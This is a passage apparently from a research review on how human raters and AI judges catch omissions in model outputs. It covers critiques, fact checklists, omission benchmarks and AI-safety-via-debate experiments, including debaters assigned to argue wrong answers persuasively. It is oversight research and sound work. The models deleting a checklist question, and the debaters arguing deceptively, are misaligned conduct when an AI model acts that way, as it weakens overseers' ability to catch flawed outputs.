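GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers given these reviews found no more problems than developers working alone, who found about half. If they had kept the problems GPT-4 found and searched as hard as before, and if they and GPT-4 had missed problems independently, they would have found about 1 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%. The differences between the groups in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

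Overlap could explain part of the shortfall, since GPT-4 probably found easy problems that developers would have noticed anyway. But the developers who started with GPT-4's review also seem to have searched less. They kept 89% of its comments on average and added about 4.7 problems of their own, compared with 7.7 for those who started without one. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines of code, while the developers without a review commented on 484.

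Most of GPT-4's additional findings were unimportant. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, GPT-4's additional findings 1.6, and unaided developers' additional findings 1.8.

The experiment was small, so the true detection rate for developers with GPT-4's review could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The programs were short, and most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain rather than causing it to fail. Current critics would find more of these problems. Even so, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of newer code-review agents, cites what appears to be this experiment as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

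Saunders and colleagues found a clear benefit from critiques, while Tufano and colleagues did not. One possible reason is that the unaided raters of summaries found only 27% of the intended flaws, which left more room for improvement. These raters were also told to read no more than necessary, which could have made the suggestions especially useful. But they seem to have searched less when they had help. Aided raters used about as many suggested critiques as unaided raters wrote in total, and listed about 50% more flaws overall, so they must have written only about half as many critiques themselves. Some of the critiques they didn't write would have duplicated suggestions.

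A better critic does not remove this risk. The developers with the complete list were right to keep nearly all of it, but the same trust would be harmful with an incomplete list. As critics improve, raters will have fewer chances to find a flaw that the critic missed, and they may lose the habit of looking. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

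False critiques can show when raters trust a critic too much, as Riley and colleagues' false marks did. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar test with 12 experts who scored teaching videos. They first scored each video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. As with a reverse display, a test of critiques should also include some real flaws that the critic does not mention.

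Outputs that the AI critic doesn't comment on need attention too. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the critic comments on 60 of those and on 180 of the sound ones. Of the 760 outputs without comments, 40 are flawed. That is about 5%, roughly half the overall rate of 10%, but a rater who skipped all 760 would miss 40 of the 100 flawed outputs.

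## Listing what an output should contain and checking each item

A critic usually starts from the output, as most raters do. An alternative is to start from the source, list the facts the output should contain, and look for each one. Raters then answer presence checks, which are closed questions such as "Does the summary mention that the drug can damage the liver?" These replace the open question "Is anything missing?", which gives raters no clue about where to look.

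### The method on the five drug trials

Someone reads the review and lists its material facts before looking at the summary, because a person who reads a fluent summary first might list only the facts it contains. Each item should be a single fact. If an item says "two trials found that the drug worked and it can damage the liver" and the summary includes only half of that, a rater can't clearly mark the item as present or missing.

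Next, they grade each fact's importance to a named reader, in this case a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug. Fox and colleagues use three grades. A critical fact could change what the reader does or protect someone from harm. A supporting fact makes the account more complete, and a peripheral one has no practical consequence.

The rater then reads the summary and marks each fact as present, weakened or absent. If a summary advised "regular blood tests" without mentioning the liver, the rater would mark the liver warning as weakened. The table shows the results for the three example outputs, assuming the 40% figure comes from one of the favourable trials.

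| Fact in the review | Importance | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials found that the drug worked | Critical | Present | Present | Present |
| Three trials found that it did not | Critical | Present | Present | Absent |
| The drug can damage the liver | Critical | Present | Absent | Present |
| 40% of patients improved in one trial | Supporting | Absent (gives 60%) | Present | Present |
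| How the trials assigned patients to groups | Peripheral | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Finally, the rater applies a rule to the marks to decide which outputs to flag. If the rule is to flag any output that lacks a critical fact, the rater flags B and C.

Output A passes under this rule, although the rater happens to notice the wrong percentage because the correct one is on the list. If A had instead invented a sixth trial, the rater would have marked every item the same way. Presence checks therefore can't replace checking the output's claims against the source.

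### How AI judges handle missing text

The most detailed measurements of presence checks come from AI judges, models that rate other models' outputs. People may respond to a list differently.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to name the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The F1 score is high only if a model names most of the missing lines and few others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, although a simple program that compares two texts could solve the task.

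The researchers also tried adding lines instead of deleting them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99% at finding lines added to poems, but 74%, 30% and 33% at finding deleted ones. The added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, which probably made them stand out.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a text affects how a language model processes the other parts. A deleted line has no position in the text, so the model cannot attend to it. To test this, the researchers put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted a line, and the three models' scores on poems rose to 87%, 50% and 61%. This fits their explanation, but the markers also showed where the gaps were, which could have helped even if attention was not the cause. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may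 do better.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar difference when models reviewed answer keys, which are meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. Models caught planted extra answers six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After the researchers subtracted false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the rate for omissions could be due to chance. A reviewer has to work out the list again to find a missing answer.

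Current models also overlook omissions if nobody asks about them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models judge security reports on simulated cloud-computing systems. The judges could see a full inventory of each system but had no checklist. They passed every correct report, but they passed 75% to 100% of the reports that left out one of the two main findings as well.

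### Notes with one missing fact

Fox and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using 495 of the 500 pairs of clinical notes they had built. In 293 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered fact.

The researchers tried eight versions of an AI judge, all using the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the judge had to look for missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the version without the flaw, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.5.

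The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the four that included an instruction to look for missing information scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge has no clean version of a note to compare it with. On single notes, the yes-or-no versions of the judge that looked for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the clean ones, for a d′ of about 0.2 to 0.3. The versions that gave scores flagged fewer notes but were no better at separating the two groups. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions and errors at similar rates, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to AI judges.

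The researchers considered a detector usable if its detection rate clearly exceeded its false-alarm rate and it flagged at most 10% of clean notes. Changing the questions, the answer format or the number of votes did not produce one. However, explicitly instructing another judge to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6%, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. By the usual formula, d′ rose from about 0.05 to 0.5.

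The researchers also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. None of the gains carried over to new notes. One of the winning prompts instructed the judge to list the facts in the consultation and check each one. The judge could not do this properly because the researchers had not allowed it to reason.

### What a list of facts changed

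When Fox and colleagues allowed the judge to reason, it caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. With the same prompt but no reasoning, it caught 23.0% and flagged 21.9%.

The researchers also designed a method that splits the check into three stages. First, a model lists about 39 facts from the consultation without seeing the note. The second stage removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest, and the third marks each remaining fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note. The method flags a note if a critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%.

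These are the two AI checkers from the earlier comparison of planted and natural flaws. The single prompt costs about 5 cents per note and gives only a score. The staged method costs 45 cents per note, but it identifies the missing fact, so a rater can look it up. On real notes from commercial AI scribes, the staged method flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them it identified the same missing fact as the earlier audit.

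Both methods caught a larger share of the omissions that the researchers had graded as critical (39.7% for the staged method and 58.9% for the single prompt), but they still missed most omissions overall. In their audit of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues conclude that finding such flaws remains mainly a human reviewer's job.

Most of the improvement came from requiring a separate answer for each fact. On a smaller set of pairs, a judge that gave one overall score rated the note with the omission below the other note in the pair 57% of the time. When the researchers gave the judge the list of facts but still asked for one score, it did so 63% of the time, an increase within the normal variation between runs. A simpler staged method, which marked each fact on a similar list as present or absent, reached 79%. Organisations that give raters a list should therefore have them mark every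 item.

How the answers are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average, so clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with omissions contained 92.9%. The researchers caught 7.6% of the omissions by flagging notes with a low average, and 20.6% by using the same answers to flag any missing critical fact, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1% in both cases.

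The staged method was worse at finding false statements. When the researchers ranked notes by the share of facts present, the method scored 0.66 on added or altered content, compared with 0.94 for the best ordinary judge. This is the same weakness as with the invented sixth trial.

Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and his team designed the staged method. Fox was also the physician who reviewed ten notes on which the staged method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. He sided with the staged method every time, without knowing which verdict came from which method. The test may favour methods that list facts, because the researchers built it by listing facts and removing them. This is less of a concern because a cruder method with its own prompts ranked the pairs about equally well. The team published the pairs and prompts, so others can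 repeat the work.

### Lists in the hands of people

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested checklists with people who were judging model outputs. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no questions for each request without seeing any answers. The questions could cover needs the request didn't mention, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers chose difficult pairs of answers, such as ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

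Two experienced annotators judged 100 pairs of answers with each kind of list. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with the experts' lists and 61% with lists written by Google's Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini scored 83% with the experts' lists and 54% with its own. The annotators never worked without a list, so the experiment shows that a list's quality matters a great deal, but it does not show how much a good list helps compared with no list. It also did not count omissions separately.

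Evidence from human-written work comes closer to answering that question. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a clinical trial. After online training, each assessed one manuscript with a tool that divided eight reporting topics into specific points, and marked whether the manuscript gave the information required for each point. A ninth item asked whether the main outcome had changed since the trial was registered. Chauvin and colleagues compared these answers with the journals' existing reviewer reports on the same manuscripts, checking both against the judgement of two experts.

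On the eight reporting topics, the junior researchers using the tool caught 86% of the gaps, compared with 20% for ordinary review. They also raised more false alarms, at 39% compared with 23%. Their d′ was about 1.3, compared with about −0.1 for ordinary review, so they were better at telling gaps from adequate reporting, not just harsher. Each manuscript was checked by one junior researcher, while ordinary review used an average of 2.5 people.

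This was not a randomised trial, and the two groups had different tasks. The junior researchers had training and only had to check reporting. The ordinary reviewers had to assess the whole paper and were not specifically asked to check these topics, so they may have noticed gaps without mentioning them. The study therefore measures the combined effect of a list, training and a narrower task.

Results also varied widely by topic. On trial registration, the junior researchers caught 89% of the gaps and flagged 5% of the manuscripts that the experts considered adequate. On harms, the topic closest to the liver warning, they caught 97% of the gaps but also flagged 92% of the adequate manuscripts. The tool counted a topic as incomplete if any point was missing, while the experts looked for gaps serious enough to obstruct a systematic review. In training, the junior researchers had answered every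 registration exercise correctly but only 41% of those on harms.

Simply sending reviewers a list seems to do much less. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials in which some reviewers were emailed descriptions of ten important items and asked to check each one. In the first trial, which covered 243 published articles, those whose reviewers were sent the email adequately reported 69.3% of the items, compared with 66.6% for the others. In the second, which covered 178 published plans for clinical trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

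Speich and colleagues did not measure how many gaps the reviewers found, and authors or editors could have ignored the reviewers' comments. But the contrast with the junior researchers fits the results for AI judges. The online tool required an answer to every point, while busy reviewers could skim the email.

### Facts missing from the list

A list can only help with the facts it contains. In the security reports, six hand-written checks caught every planted flaw, as expected, since they were written with those flaws in mind. The first two checks caught 52%, and the first four caught 74%.

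Models often write incomplete lists. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating lists, which recovered only 26% to 54% of the items on experts' lists. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing on the experts' lists, so raters using them would also have spent much of their time on the wrong questions.

In one example, a user asked how much 120,000 would earn over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' list required an answer to point out the missing rate. The model's list covered the arithmetic instead, so a rater who followed it would have favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3% without a caveat over one that asked the user for the rate.

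Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in simple tasks with complete answer keys. They gave models a short list of words and asked for every word that met a rule, such as containing a double letter. As the models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging one word at a time, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 for writing the full set. Most of the remaining errors were omissions. These models had to answer without reasoning first, and reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1 on this kind of task. Reasoning may help less with choosing the material facts in a medical review, which doesn't follow a simple rule like these.

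As with critiques, raters may neglect whatever is not on the list, which could include the most unusual and dangerous omissions. Suppose they catch 30% of omissions without a list. With a list, they catch 90% of omitted facts that are on it but only 10% of those that are not. If half of the omitted facts are on the list, the overall detection rate rises to 50%, but the rate for unlisted facts falls by two thirds.

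Asgari and colleagues tested AI judges on this problem by adding a real security weakness to each system's inventory after writing the checks. One version of the checklist ended with an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. With that question included, the judge failed every report that omitted the added weakness. When Claude models revised the checklist, they deleted the question as too vague, and the judge then caught only 8% to 25% of these omissions.

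This seems to conflict with the results for clinical notes, where judges did badly when asked about missing information in general. One likely reason is that an inventory is already a list of facts, while a conversation is not. The two tests also used different models as judges. For human raters, a final question such as "Does the source contain anything else this reader needs?" is easy to add, but it helps only if they have read the source.

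Two people could make the list more complete by writing separate lists and combining them, and an AI could suggest further facts. A rater should then remove irrelevant items, because each one adds work and can cause false alarms.

### Disagreements about importance

A long list of ungraded items can make almost every output look flawed. The cruder method that ranked pairs well in the tests by Fox and colleagues checked notes against about 62 ungraded facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

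Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If a rater wrongly marks a fact as absent 2% of the time, and any absence leads to a flag, the rater will wrongly flag 18% of sound outputs with a list of ten facts (1 − 0.98^10) and 54% with a list of 38. In the researchers' notes, 27% of the graded facts were critical, which suggests that a list of 38 would have about ten critical facts. Checking only those would save time and prevent many false alarms.

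Allowing one missing item is a riskier solution. Asgari and colleagues found that this raised the share of correct reports that passed a strict model-written checklist from 6% to 69%, but a summary that omitted only the liver warning would also pass.

Grading works only if people agree on what is critical. Two AI models that graded the same details without guidance had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written rules, two models reached 0.66, though they were a different pair grading a larger set of facts. The rules ask questions in a fixed order:

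1. Would a competent doctor plausibly do something different if the note had this error? If so, the fact is critical.
2. Would the error remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk? If so, the fact is critical.
3. Would it substantially weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting.
4. Otherwise, the fact is peripheral.

An outside clinician who applied the rules to 12 findings gave the same grade as the models for nine and differed by one grade for the other three. This agreement is encouraging, but the boundary between grades still matters. When Fox regraded ten facts that had caused the staged method to flag notes, he at first considered only one critical, then six after a second look with more context.

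Moving the boundary to also flag notes for missing supporting facts raised the staged method's detection rate from 24.6% to 59.0%, but raised its false-alarm rate from 2.7% to 35.7%. Its d′ fell by half, to about 0.6, because good notes often leave out supporting facts.

Human raters can disagree about individual items even when they agree overall. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people scored students' written answers against detailed criteria. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics, while overall ratings were more reliable. Piloting the list with several raters on a few outputs can show which items need clearer wording.

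### Present but easy to miss

A reader can miss a fact even when a check confirms that the output contains it. In 57 of the notes with omissions, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement of it elsewhere. The staged method caught none of these omissions and the single prompt caught four, about as many as would be expected from its false-alarm rate.

These omissions can matter even when the fact is still elsewhere in the note. In about 90% of such cases, the remaining statement was under a different heading. A doctor who looks for a drug allergy in the allergy section could miss one that appears only in the treatment plan. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this. Raters could similarly ask whether the fact appears where the reader would look for it.

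Emphasis is harder to check. Suppose an output D describes the two favourable trials in four paragraphs, then mentions the three unfavourable ones and the liver warning in its last sentence. It passes every critical item in the table and scores 2/2 − 3/3 = 0 on the balance measure used by Giannouris and colleagues, the same as a perfectly balanced summary. Their experiment showed that a summary can be slanted without leaving facts out.

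One remedy is to add to the list the conclusion a reader should draw. Before seeing the output, the person who reads the review could write "most of the trials found that the drug did not work, and it can damage the liver". The rater would then read the output once at normal speed, write down what a busy doctor would conclude from it, and compare that with the conclusion on the list. This takes more judgement than checking whether each fact is present, and raters will disagree more often, but it can expose output D even though no single fact is missing.

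## Showing raters the opposing case

Someone assigned to argue against an output has more reason to look for facts that count against it than someone who is only listing facts. The three missing trials, for example, are the best material for arguing against output C. Several research groups have therefore tested whether raters judge better when they hear from both sides.

### One adviser, two cases or a debate

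In most of these experiments, the rater chooses between two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. For the drug review, the question might be "Do the trials show that the drug works?" Researchers have presented the arguments in three ways.

In a setup researchers call consultancy, one adviser, either a person or a model, argues for a single answer, and the rater can usually ask questions. An adviser arguing for "yes" would describe the two favourable trials. Researchers often assign the adviser the wrong answer in half of the cases, to imitate a persuasive model that raters can't trust.

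The rater reads a case for each answer side by side, and neither case includes a reply to the other. The case for "no" would describe the three unfavourable trials.

In a debate, the two sides also answer each other. The "yes" side could reply that the three unfavourable trials enrolled only 60 patients between them, and the "no" side could dispute the figure or explain why those trials still matter.

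*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares all three using an AI model as the judge, so human raters may respond differently. On harder questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two cases and 65.7% with a debate. On easier questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Most of the gain came from seeing both sides, and replies helped mainly on the harder questions.

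### What an opponent needs

An adviser defending output C has no incentive to mention the unfavourable trials, but an opponent does. A more one-sided selection leaves out more evidence that the opponent can present, so debate should be particularly good at helping raters detect selective use of evidence.

For this to work, the opponent has to know about the missing trials, which requires access to the whole review and not just the summary. The opponent also has to prove that the trials exist, because a rater who can't see the review can't tell a real trial from an invented one. Finally, the rater has to recognise that the trials change the conclusion.

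A failure at any of these points leaves the omission hidden. Suppose an opponent finds the missing trials 80% of the time, can prove its finding in 90% of those cases, and then convinces the rater that the trials matter 70% of the time. The debate would expose the omission about half the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 50%).

The question being debated also affects whether an omission comes up. If the two sides debate whether the drug works, neither gains by mentioning that it can damage the liver, so the omission in output B could go unmentioned. An opponent has a reason to raise it only if the question is something like "Does this summary tell a doctor enough to prescribe the drug safely?" The experiments below were about which answer or claim was correct, not whether a summary was complete.

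### Raters who can open the source

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested showing people opposing arguments side by side. They hired experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, taken from a draft of Pang and colleagues' reading test. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations.

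The raters were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Depending on the condition, they saw the whole story alone, with both sides' quotations, or with quotations and arguments. Clicking a quotation took them to that place in the story. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit.

The arguments could have been weak because neither writer had to answer the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by having new writers attack the existing arguments. The raters, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgement. After reading both rounds of arguments, they chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained.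 With quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, raters abstained more often, but the arguments still didn't help. The debate display that Jain and colleagues tested on Gemini's answers also brought no significant gain.

In one counter-argument, a writer defending a wrong answer accused the other side of an omission. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship, and the right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. In the wrong answer, the masters were bounty hunters, and the writer called the opposing argument deceptive because "it fails to show the ill intent" of the masters. This sounds like the kind of criticism raters should want to hear, but they still have to decide whether the missing fact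 matters.

### Raters who see only quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions from the same reading test but showed raters only the arguments and short quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations to certify that they were word for word. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the whole story. Raters could question the debaters and decide when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score.

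Raters were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. The researchers suggest that debaters need less evidence than a single adviser because a claim is more credible when an opponent has the chance to refute it and can't. The groups were not perfectly matched, because the researchers added the single adviser several months after the debates began and the participants changed over time.

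The debaters' skill seems to matter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, raters were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% with one adviser, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did and was bad at defending wrong answers. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and current models argue much better.

### Claims about which raters have opinions

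Raters are more likely to have opinions about a medical treatment than about an obscure science fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, both before and after three rounds with either one GPT-4o adviser or two GPT-4o debaters.

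Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. The benefit was clearest for people with mainstream beliefs, who ended at 71.1% with debate and about 56% with one adviser. Debate mainly made them less likely to abandon correct answers, which they did in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Sceptics ended at 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with one adviser, a difference that was not statistically significant.

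Debate's advantage could come partly from the choice of raters. All 68 raters started with the single adviser, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had also had practice by then. But the debate and single-adviser sessions began at similar accuracy, which suggests that selection is not the whole explanation.

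Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having each person judge only one topic. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the raters to start with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters and advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser.

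The debate group's accuracy rose by 16 points, but it started below 50%, so even people who became unsure and guessed would have improved. The groups' final scores differed by about nine points, which could be chance because each group had fewer than 100 people. Combining raters' verdicts seemed to help more. When the researchers grouped raters and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

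### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what raters could see, what evidence stood behind the quotations, and what the researchers compared debate with.

| Experiment | Raters' access to the source | Evidence behind quotations | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Whole story, for a limited time | Raters could look in the story | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotations only) |
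| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Software certified the wording | 84% | 74% (one adviser) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debaters' citations only | Search excerpts expanded by GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% (one adviser) |
| Carro and colleagues | None | No source text | 57.6% | 48.8% (one adviser) |

Debate's usefulness depended most clearly on whether raters could see the source. Raters who could open the story got what they needed from it and from the quotations, so the arguments only gave them more to read in the time they had. Raters who couldn't see the source had to rely on the debaters, and an opponent was their only protection against a misleading account. Carro and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work, including an experiment with debaters optimised for persuasiveness. Debate helped when debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but it gave no consistent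 advantage over answering directly without such a text.

Certified quotations seem less decisive. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters both factual and misinformation sources, and GPT-4o had expanded the search excerpts, so a quotation didn't prove what the original page contained. Debate still had an advantage of about ten points, the same as in the experiment with certified quotations. But proof still matters for omissions, because if the opponent of output C could invent a sixth, unfavourable trial, a rater without the review couldn't rule it out.

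The comparison groups may matter as much as the source, because an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. In the COVID-19 experiment, the detailed results imply that raters were right about 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would be more accurate than they were with debate as long as the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. For Michael and colleagues' experiment, a rougher calculation gives a break-even point of about 86%. An organisation that wants to catch mistakes might still prefer debate, since raters in the COVID-19 experiment accepted the wrong answer in about 63% of the sessions with a wrong adviser but in only 30% of the debates.

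### Raters who misjudge the evidence

Raters can see all the important facts and still give them the wrong weight. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories they had not read and picked the culprit. Each debater opened with a selection of true facts that favoured its own side, then gave arguments and rebuttals.

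In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a style designed to mislead, making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or using an early claim to anchor the rater's judgement. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the other side could reply. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

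Raters were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so on average they did little better than guessing. But the experiment used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so the two stories in which the true side spoke first could have been easier.

Among raters who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better raters may be more likely to look at physical evidence, but it would be easy to test whether telling raters to do so helps. For output C, the equivalent would be telling raters to compare the size and quality of the five trials before considering either side's interpretation.

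### A model that is usually right

Raters usually expect a model to be right much more than half the time. This expectation can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people in two experiments that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

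The first experiment had 192 participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. (The paper identifies the model as GPT-3.5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.) Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

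Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave. Those who read both arguments ended at 73% and the others at 69%, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved from their first answer to their last.

The arguments did seem to help where the model was wrong. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases, and people who had read both arguments did so significantly more often. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

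Reading both arguments also made people defer less. Someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer would have ended about 74% confident after reading the arguments and 83% confident without them. The researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. But participants who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because trusting the model helps when it is right three times out of four. Giving both sides equal space can make a well-supported answer look more doubtful than it is.

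The second experiment tested research guidance instead of opposing arguments. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was correct 75% of the time, and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

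People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the 67 people in the first wave, the guidance group did slightly worse (72% compared with 74%), and that difference was statistically significant. The gap disappeared in a smaller second wave, which had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers. The guidance may have failed to improve accuracy partly because it was weak. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

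Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of an answer's claims. Output C would be especially dangerous for such a rater, because each successful check would make the summary seem more reliable.

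Other explanations are possible. Everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before doing research, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of seeing it. The questions were also hard, and some web pages may have led people to the wrong answer. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This group is too small to show whether GPT-4's answers helped or hurt.

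Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, both in the original data and in a replication. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

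The reanalysis suggests a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit will shrink as models improve. The evidence is indirect, since people probably also had longer conversations about harder questions. This explanation also doesn't account for why people with the model did better on the reading questions in the same study.

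### Evidence that neither side mentions

None of these experiments scored omitted evidence separately. The closest is an error analysis by Michael and colleagues, who recorded why raters chose the wrong answer. In 52% of the mistakes with one adviser, the rater failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed.

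Combined with the overall error rates, these figures imply that missing evidence contributed to a wrong answer in about 14% of sessions with one adviser and 7% of debates. That fits the idea that an opponent brings up evidence the other side would hide. But the two categories are not quite the same, and each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes. The analysis also leaves out sessions in which key evidence never came up but the rater still chose the right answer.

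In the same analysis, the rater had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the mistakes after debates. In 25%, the rater had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. An organisation could prevent these early decisions by requiring at least two rounds.

A direct test could use the drug summaries, with one debater defending output C as a fair account of the review and another attacking it. The researchers would record whether the opponent mentioned the three missing trials, whether it quoted them, and whether the rater gave them as a reason for the verdict. If the debate failed, these records would show whether the opponent or the rater was responsible.

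The test would also need debates about sound summaries, because an opponent whose job is to attack will always find something missing. Raters who hear a forceful complaint about a trivial gap may flag a good summary. The experiments so far can't show how often this would happen, because their raters chose between two answers or judged a claim true or false.

Another group of raters should see only each side's quotations, without the arguments. When Parrish and colleagues let raters open the source, only the quotations helped. If quotations work as well for omissions, an organisation could ask an opponent for the passages that a summary should have included instead of running a debate.

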